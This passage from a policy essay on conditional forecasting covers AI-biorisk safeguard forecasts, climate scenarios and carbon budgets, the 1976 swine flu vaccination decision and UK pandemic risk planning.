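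A difference of four centuries matters a great deal to a funder whose projects are useful only if they succeed by 2045, but less to someone building institutions meant to last. One sceptic thought "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because both were far too high. That is right for any measure with a threshold below 1%, but it would be wrong for a halt to AI development if the halt were justified only above 10%. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12%, almost exactly the threshold for the $1 trillion programme considered earlier, which would remove a tenth of the risk.

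### AI and the risk of a human-caused epidemic

In a later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute chose a nearer and better-defined danger and asked directly about safeguards. 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then gave new estimates under various assumptions about AI's abilities and the precautions in place.

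| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the forecast is that safeguards would reduce the risk in the influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%. The abstract leaves out the 1.25% and gives only 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4%, which can be misread as a fall from 1.5% to 0.4%. The safeguards were a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary, protection against users who try to bypass the models' restrictions, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% applies to all these measures together,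 so it doesn't show what any one of them would achieve.

The forecast rises from 0.3% to 1.5% because a high test score is a sign that AI could help people make dangerous viruses. Training a model to fail the test without removing the underlying knowledge would not reduce the risk. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is closer to a measure of the safeguards' effect, because both figures assume the same ability to make influenza virus, but confounding is still possible. Forecasters might assume that governments strict enough to require screening would also be better at containing outbreaks, which would exaggerate the benefit of the safeguards. Or they might assume that governments had acted because of a near miss, which would hide some of the benefit. Asking forecasters to imagine that a court or a lottery had imposed the safeguards would reduce both problems.

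If the safeguards cause the fall, they lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save more than 850 lives a year on average. A legislator could compare that figure with the cost of the safeguards, but would also have to allow for the chance that AI never gives half of non-experts this ability, in which case the safeguards would prevent fewer deaths.

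Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead builds an explicit model of how AI assistance could lead to an epidemic, using historical cases and expert judgement. Righetti considers a scenario in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan attacks. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-point increase implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The inputs are uncertain, but the model is meant to estimate how much AI assistance would change the risk, and critics can dispute each step separately.

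Most participants had expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. Given their conditional forecast, the experts should then have moved their estimate of the risk towards 1.5%.

A different panel of 77 forecasters, surveyed later, again gave a median of 0.3%, even though its definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two panels may have held different views, and the later panel's estimates ranged widely, with a quarter of its members at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%. Alternatively, people who imagined AI passing the test so early may have been imagining a world of much faster progress in general. A conditional forecast of that kind is a poor guide to what people will believe once the condition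 is met.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed the later panel before and after a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those who could use AI models and the internet, and by 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecasts had been 27% for the group with AI and 12% for the group without it. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least.

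After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel also estimated that the median would rise to 0.7% if the trial were repeated with newer models and 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, a plan and a motive.

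Random assignment makes the trial good evidence of how access to those models affected novices' skills. The trial can't show how much those skills affect the chance of an epidemic, which the forecasters still had to judge. The models dated from the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much today's models could help.

### The Metaculus workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, tried in 2023 to compare policies directly. Over two days, about 20 experts and professional forecasters considered four possible worlds in 2030 that differed in how quickly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. The participants identified developments that might lead to each world, and the organisers looked for American policies or agreements between companies that could influence the most important of these developments.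 Teams that included both experts and forecasters then predicted the results.

For policies on computer hardware, forecasters estimated the probability that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median estimate was 51% with such policies and 68% without them. This is only an intermediate step, so a policymaker would still need to know how the number of leading developers affects the risk. Fewer developers might find it easier to agree on precautions, but each would also have more power. Metaculus acknowledged that the policies would have other important effects.

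On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one or two could have moved a median substantially. Metaculus said the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience" and warned against treating them as fully authoritative.

One of the scenarios has the same problem as the forecasts about a pause. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, causing resignations, suicides and an assassination, and the outcry leads to an international treaty banning the largest training runs. A forecast of the risk given such a treaty would also reflect whatever people learned from the attack, so it would not suit a government considering a treaty before any attack.

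### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

By 2026 some people who had been enthusiastic about forecasting doubted that it was worth the money. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold estimates that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The movement's supporters can point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities, but the writer knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to demonstrably better decisions. The writer thinks funders started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for problems to apply it to, and argues that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would go to answering important questions and much less to platforms and software.

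Josh Rosenberg, the Institute's chief executive and first author of the report on the adversarial collaboration, replied in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). He agreed with many of the criticisms and was unsure whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future. But he said the Institute's work had influenced AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable, and informed American national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. He also argued that the most useful forecasts for decision-makers are often conditional on policies, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that prediction markets have no good way of producing them.

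His best public example concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which asked researchers to propose better tests of AI's abilities, partly because of the 2022 tournament. Forecasters there had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and the results suggested that progress on those tests would not settle disagreements about AI's impact. The funder cited the tournament in its public call for proposals. This is reasonable evidence of influence, since the case for new tests would have been weaker if forecasters had expected the old ones to remain useful for decades. But the forecasts that mattered were about tests, and the funder might have issued the same call whether the tournament's median for extinction was 0.38% or 3%. The funder was also already paying for the Institute's research, including the conditional trees and the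 adversarial collaboration.

Another reader replied that saying forecasts had informed a policy didn't show that they had improved it. A third thought the companies' policies were poor and would probably have been similar without the Institute, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree. He said the Institute had shown its confidential cases to its funders and asked them to judge their value. That may help the funders decide whether to continue, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts their judgement.

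Forecasting would pay for itself if it made $10 billion of spending just 1% more effective, since the gain would match the $100 million that the critic complains about. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science research, was confident that organisations and governments with combined budgets of more than $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but she thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with them. She suggested identifying the programmes that do use forecasts, finding out what share of the budget they control, and estimating how far the forecasts shift that spending. She knew of no randomised trial that could settle the matter, but she was working on one.

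## Scenarios, carbon budgets and likelihoods in climate policy

Climate scientists have given governments conditional forecasts since 1990, and some governments have based laws on them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates how much the world would warm if emissions followed each of several paths, called scenarios. It doesn't publish one overall probability of climate disaster.

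Emissions scenarios separate two sources of uncertainty. Physics determines how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which scientists can estimate from temperature records, evidence of past climates and computer models. Emissions depend on what people decide, partly in reaction to the forecasts. In a model, scientists set the emissions themselves, so they estimate P(warming|do(emissions)). A government's reasons for choosing an emissions path therefore can't distort the result the way they did in the example where a helpful pause in AI development looked harmful.

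### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to name any as the most likely. In its 2001 assessment, it used 35 of them to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, but did not say how likely 5.8°C was.

The Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that society had to assess how likely serious warming was before it could decide how to respond. He warned that if the experts who wrote the IPCC's scenarios wouldn't estimate their likelihood, people who knew less would do it for them. Within months, two climate modellers had treated all 35 scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7–4.9°C for warming. Equal weighting is also a judgement about likelihood, and a poor one, because the resulting range depends on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC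 happened to write.

Grübler and Nakicenovic, two of those authors, disagreed with Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study every potential outcome and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, which are impossible for the next century's economic and political choices. This objection would rule out most subjective probabilities, including useful ones about elections and wars.

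A better reason for leaving out the probabilities is that some users don't need them. Governments negotiating over global emissions are choosing between the paths, so they need to know what each path would cause. Schneider's argument is weak for them but strong for a coastal town deciding how high to build its sea wall, because the town has no influence over global emissions and needs to know how likely each path is.

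Schneider later moved towards a compromise. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) calculated the chance that each of several pathways would cross various thresholds for dangerous warming, without estimating which pathway the world would follow. Pathways that temporarily overshot a target were more likely to cross a threshold than those that approached the target gradually, even when both led to the same eventual warming. A negotiator could use that result without a headline probability of catastrophe.

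In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues describe the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. They still give no probabilities, because calculating them would require subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. But they are making rough probability estimates, since they require every scenario to be "plausible", which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

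### The worst case that became business as usual

The dispute over the RCP8.5 scenario showed how people can misinterpret a scenario that lacks even a rough probability. RCP8.5, published in 2011, assumed that carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and coal use would grow fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), explain that its designers chose it from around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

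Treating RCP8.5 as the baseline without climate policy exaggerates what policy has achieved. Warming by 2100 under the new medium scenario, which reflects current policies, is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C lower than the average of the older scenarios without climate policy. Even the second comparison is uncertain, because nobody can observe a world without climate policy. Still, climate researchers have a set of published baselines to use, and AI forecasters have no comparable set.

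| Emissions assumed | Central estimate of warming by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | about 4.5°C | |
| Average of older scenarios without climate policy | about 3.5°C | |
| New high scenario, with policies rolled back | about 3.3°C | 2.5–4.4°C |
| New medium scenario, with current policies | 2.8°C | 2.1–3.7°C |

Van Vuuren and colleagues now say that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor are implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. President Trump responded that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" A year earlier, he had signed an executive order criticising federal agencies for relying on RCP8.5. Scientists have also retired the most optimistic scenario, as Harvey reports in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (2026). Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the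 new high scenario because the climate may be more sensitive than expected, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

Dropping the worst case made no difference for at least one practical purpose, adaptation planning in the Netherlands. *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, found no reason to replace the national scenarios that planners use, because the upper and lower limits of those scenarios remain possible.

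### Carbon budgets

A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit and have a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated limit. Scientists can calculate one because warming is almost proportional to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. Leaving out some smaller corrections,

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − further warming from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne.

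Users of a carbon budget choose a probability of staying below a temperature limit, then read off how much can still be emitted. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the budget from the start of 2026 at 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance. The difference is a little over two years of emissions at the current rate. The latest figure, from the Global Carbon Project's November announcement, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), is 150 billion tonnes. The announcement gives no probability, so it isn't clear how much the two sources really disagree.

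A budget this small is very sensitive to revision. The 50% figure was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, although people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Scientists had found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely cancelled out the year's emissions. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, a revision of only 0.02°C is enough to offset a year of emissions.

Courts and legislators have used carbon budgets to set targets. The German Advisory Council on the Environment calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 as its share of a global budget with a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court observed that the country's climate law would let Germany use nearly all of its share by 2030, leaving drastic cuts to younger people. The judges didn't treat the figure as exact, but they ordered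 parliament to set targets for the years after 2030. The figure probably affected the ruling, because a budget twice as large would have removed most of the court's concern about 2030. Parliament then moved its deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it dropped the binding annual limits for individual sectors, such as transport, but kept the national targets.

Britain's Committee on Climate Change also based its advice on probabilities that depended on emissions. In 2008 it looked for global pathways that would keep expected warming close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C very low, for example below 1%. It then recommended that Britain cut emissions by 80% by 2050, and Parliament put that target into law. In 2019 Parliament replaced it with a net-zero target.

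### The damage from one more tonne

The social cost of carbon expresses an intervention effect in money. Economists run a model of the economy and climate twice, the second time with one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and add up the additional damage in every later year. With a yearly discount rate d, which gives less weight to later damage,

social cost = sum over years t of (damage with the extra tonne − damage without it) ÷ (1 + d)^t.

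In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes $190 of damage at a discount rate of 2%, and $340 at 1.5%. The government's previous central figure was $51. A rule that cuts emissions at $100 a tonne is worthwhile at $190, but at $51 it is worthwhile only if it has other benefits.

American regulators began using the social cost of carbon widely after a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards for light trucks in 2007. The officials who wrote those standards had given no monetary value to lower emissions, and the judges wrote that the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies later included the figure in their analyses of vehicle standards and appliance efficiency rules. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that produced the government's estimates and withdrew its work. That May, the White House budget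 office told agencies to leave the figure out unless a law required it.

The social cost of carbon changed fewer decisions than its prominence suggests. Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, examined major federal regulations since 2008 and found that including it generally didn't change whether the preferred policy looked better than doing nothing. Many of the rules already looked better because of their other benefits, such as lower fuel bills.

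### Current policies and pledges

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the warming expected under current policies with what is expected if governments keep their promises. *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 UNEP projected 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully met their latest pledges. Joeri Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the UNEP report, gives 2.1°C if countries also achieve their net-zero targets. Fully meeting the latest pledges would therefore avoid about 0.2°C of warming, and achieving the net-zero targets would avoid another 0.5°C.

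Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that governments' pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, whereas returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot would require a 45% cut. The scenario with the larger cut has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The gap between pledged and required cuts has narrowed since 2025, but Rogelj warns that this isn't progress. Earlier delays put the old 1.5°C pathways out of reach, so UNEP now measures the gap against a weaker benchmark.

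Under the Paris Agreement, countries must submit new pledges every five years and take account of a joint review of their progress. The review completed in 2023 cited projections of 2.1–2.8°C of warming if countries fully carried out their pledges. But the agreement imposes no penalty for a pledge that is too weak, and the United States left it for a second time in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to the warming expected under the pledges.

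### How readers interpret "very likely"

The IPCC often expresses probabilities in words with fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers were generally too close to 50%, even from people who could consult the official definitions. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought the answers closer to those definitions.

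Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 10,792 people in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Answers again tended towards 50%, and combining words with numbers again brought them closer to the official meanings.

The error makes likely events seem less likely and unlikely ones more likely. Catastrophes are usually described as "unlikely" or "very unlikely", so it would make readers more worried about them than intended. Even if everyone understood the phrases correctly, they would be too vague for many decisions. "Very unlikely" covers both 0.1% and 9%, and an action worth taking only when the probability is above 4% would be justified at 9% but not at 0.1%.

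### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how two kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to a common fund. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

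Most groups facing a known threshold avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

The incentives explain why. Suppose a group is about to contribute exactly 150 chips and the threshold is known to be 150. A student who holds back a €1 chip saves 95 cents, after giving up the 5-cent payment, but loses €15 when disaster follows. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back the chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the student 15 cents on average, plus the 5-cent payment, so keeping the chip gains the student 80 cents on average. The group as a whole loses €2 on average, before counting the €1 the student saved.

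With these payoffs, a student gains by contributing the last chip only if the threshold's possible range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Unlike the students, countries can punish one another through trade, and their choices last for decades. Still, the games suggest that better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be may do little to increase cooperation while the threshold for triggering it remains uncertain.

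### Weitzman's fat tail

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the most extreme possibilities should dominate climate policy. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) raises the possibility that the probabilities of very high warming fall too slowly, a pattern called a fat tail. Suppose that each doubling of a harm's size divides the chance of exceeding it by eight. If the loss grows with the square of the size, the average loss is finite. If it grows with the cube or faster, the average is infinite, because larger and larger harms keep adding to it. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that something similar can happen when people are uncertain about the climate's sensitivity and care enormously about avoiding near-zero consumption.

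William Nordhaus, who developed one of the main models used to calculate the social cost of carbon, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted the mathematics but argued that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and people see the harm as growing without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that people don't behave that way, since they accept tiny risks of disaster, such as asteroid impacts, without spending everything they have to avoid them. He also argued that governments could cut emissions faster if they learned that the climate is unusually sensitive. Weitzman doubted that they could correct course in time, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and the oceans warm slowly.

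Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss can't guide a budget, but Weitzman's argument doesn't require one. Hausfather and colleagues give about a 2% chance of at least 4°C under the new medium scenario. Suppose warming in those cases averages 4.5°C. If damage grows with the square of warming, those cases add expected damage equal to only about 5% of the damage at the central estimate of 2.8°C. If it grows with the sixth power, they add about a third. The importance of that 2% chance therefore depends on how quickly damage rises with warming, which economists know little about at such temperatures.

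### Iceland and the Atlantic circulation

Iceland's government has responded to one such extreme possibility, the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), without an agreed probability. This system of currents carries warm water north and keeps Iceland much milder than it would otherwise be. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea-surface temperatures to estimate that it would collapse around mid-century, with a 95% range of 2025–2095. Other scientists questioned whether those temperatures are a reliable measure of the currents. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that the AMOC weakened but did not completely collapse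 in any of 34 climate models.

*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025) uses model runs extended beyond 2100. The northern circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are shares of model runs, which may all have the same faults, so they aren't probabilities. But they suggest that lower emissions would reduce the risk without removing it. Some studies concern a complete collapse within this century and others a shutdown that might take until well into the next, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest.

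After Iceland's National Security Council received a briefing on the danger in September 2025, the government designated a possible collapse as a national security risk. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, told Reuters that this was the first time a specific climate phenomenon had formally come before the council as a potential existential threat. Ministries began coordinating a response and assessing the risks to food, energy, infrastructure and shipping.

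A catastrophe warning can lead a government to act even when there is no agreed probability. The government's first steps were cheap and the possible loss was enormous, so the probability needed to justify them was probably far below most of the disputed estimates. Unlike the asteroid-warning network, the government did not set a probability in advance that would trigger action, so it isn't possible to tell which estimate, if any, changed its decision.

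In October 2026, Iceland's environment ministry brought Atlantic current risks to the Arctic Circle conference, where participants focused on security and preparation and were explicit about the uncertainty, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland Brings Atlantic Current Risks to Arctic Circle* (2026). By December, experts had war-gamed a collapse of the ocean current system and warned of "severe social and economic consequences", according to Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse* (2026).

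More expensive choices will need better estimates. Rebuilding ports for sea ice or moving food production indoors would make sense much sooner if a collapse were likely by 2050 rather than only after 2100. Iceland's emissions are too small to change the risk noticeably, so its main options are to prepare and to influence larger countries. Gunnarsson, in *Iceland and the AMOC* (2026), considers whether Iceland might lead research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The case for that research depends less on the exact chance of collapse than on whether reflecting sunlight could keep the currents flowing, and what else it would do to the climate.

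## Risk ratings and epidemic models in pandemic policy

Iceland could begin preparing for a change in the Atlantic currents with a few cheap steps, but officials who face a possible pandemic may have to commit to much larger measures within weeks. In 1976 the American government decided to vaccinate the whole population against a new flu virus without an agreed estimate of how likely it was to spread. Britain rated a flu pandemic as its most serious civil emergency risk for almost 15 years before Covid-19. In March 2020 its ministers also had projections of how many people would die under different policies.

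### The 1976 swine flu programme

In February 1976 laboratories identified a new flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed about 450,000 Americans, and almost nobody under 50 was likely to be immune. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), the recollections of two officials who ran the response, reports that more than 200 recruits had caught the virus from one another, but that searches of the surrounding communities found no further cases.

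*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from interviews and official files. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. According to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't mention these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgement rather than science.

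Three days later David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo describing widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility". He set out four options, and Neustadt and Fineberg think he framed three of them to be rejected. The fourth was to buy vaccine for all 213 million Americans and give it to them within three months, at a cost of $134 million. Sencer called this a "go or no go" decision, because manufacturers had to secure eggs within about two weeks. But that deadline applied only to making the vaccine, and the government could have decided later whether to use it.

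*Cooper Endorses* recounts that David Mathews, the health secretary, did ask for the probability of a pandemic, and an official told him it was "unknown". Mathews took this to mean that it was at least above zero. He thought that was enough to justify acting, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Most of the advisers had thought a pandemic unlikely, and few had expected one as severe as 1918, but within five days Mathews was writing to the budget director without mentioning their doubts.

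President Ford got no usable number either. On 24 March he asked a room of scientists for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He announced the vaccination programme that afternoon. One of those present later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to give probabilities, according to the chapter *Reflections*. They thought precise numbers would mislead the public, and that doctors shouldn't present guesses to laymen as expertise. One adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the decision with a table of four cases: a pandemic or none, with a vaccination programme or without. In the table, public health suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. This amounts to setting the cost of acting at zero in the threshold formula, so any probability above zero justifies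 acting.

The programme did have costs, so the probability of an epidemic mattered. Some of the scientists had given their estimates anonymously to Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), who calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. If vaccination would have avoided half of a $6 billion loss, spending $134 million on it was justified only if the probability of an epidemic was above about 4.5%. On these figures, an adviser who put the probability at 2% should have opposed the programme, and one who put it at 20% should have supported it. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that at a 10% probability, offering the vaccine to everyone would not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for people aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted. The study came out on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began.

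### Asking what would change the plan

One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine but store it unless there was another outbreak. At the March meeting he asked what evidence would lead the government to stop preparing for mass vaccination and stockpile instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered. In a later letter to Sencer, quoted in the chapter *Field Trials*, Alexander suggested that there was still time to be cautious if no significant outbreak had occurred by September. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, also argued for waiting. By then no swine flu had appeared even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak.

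Sencer replied that air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could vaccinate people. His staff thought a campaign would take two to three months, and immunity took another two weeks to develop. Some state officials thought they could vaccinate everyone in six weeks to two months in a real emergency. This disagreement mattered at least as much as the one over the chance of a pandemic. About $100 million of the budget was for the vaccine itself, so storing it instead of using it right away would have saved little money. The case for waiting depended on how many people would fall ill during the delay and how much harm the vaccine might do to people who turned out not to need it.

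More than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme on 16 December. They had found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, among those vaccinated. The pandemic never came, but that doesn't show the decision was wrong, since a danger with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that nobody had specified in March what would count as a reason to stop. As long as Cooper said a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, Ford had no grounds for changing course, even after months without a new case.

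Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials ask in advance, as Alexander did, what evidence would make them change the plan and what they would change it to. They would have preferred officials to estimate a probability for each part of the problem, but they expected doctors to resist and considered Alexander's question the best substitute. Sencer could also have tied vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, much as the asteroid network tied its warnings to a 1% chance of impact.

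In 2006, Sencer and Millar still thought that overreacting was better than underreacting when lives were at stake. They pointed out that the programme's direct cost was tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for buying the vaccine, but a weaker one for giving it to people before a second outbreak. They accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserved "serious question and debate".

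Other governments saw the same evidence and chose differently. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile. The World Health Organization recommended waiting, which Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes to its member states' limited capacity to produce vaccine. A higher estimated probability would not have increased that capacity.

### Britain's highest-rated risk

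When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in 2018, officials told him that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk. They put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and estimated that a "reasonable worst case" would kill 750,000 people. Because the 3% covers every flu pandemic, including mild ones, and the 750,000 deaths assume an exceptionally bad one, it would be a mistake to multiply the two and expect 22,500 deaths a year.

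This rating led to a good deal of planning, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19. The health department published a pandemic flu strategy in 2011, and in October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a flu pandemic. The exercise found that Britain's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers then set up a board to improve them, and its work plan included draft emergency legislation and guidance on treating patients when hospitals were full.

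The work soon slowed. In February 2017 ministers had agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to slow transmission, but the board left this out of its work plan. The ministerial committee that had asked for the board never met again, and the board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Flu stayed at the top of the list throughout, so doubling the 3% could not have raised its rank.

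The 2011 strategy was mainly a plan for coping with deaths, with little on preventing them. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those would die, which would have meant as many as 837,500 deaths in the 2020 population. Hancock told the inquiry that this focus was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought it was also sensible to plan for what to do if everything else failed.

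The risk assessment's worst case for new infectious diseases other than flu did more damage. The 2019 edition put it at 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for flu. The two figures were not comparable, because the flu scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, while the other assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. Hallett concludes that this gave planners the impression that they needn't prepare separately for a new disease that could become a pandemic. If the non-flu estimate had been 200,000 deaths, it would have been much harder to justify having no plan for national testing and contact tracing.

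Officials had a chance to learn what such measures could do. In February 2016, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. Participants asked for a paper on South Korea's response to MERS in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They also asked for a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department completed neither. South Korea had meanwhile built a laboratory network that could expand testing quickly, and it used that network in January 2020.

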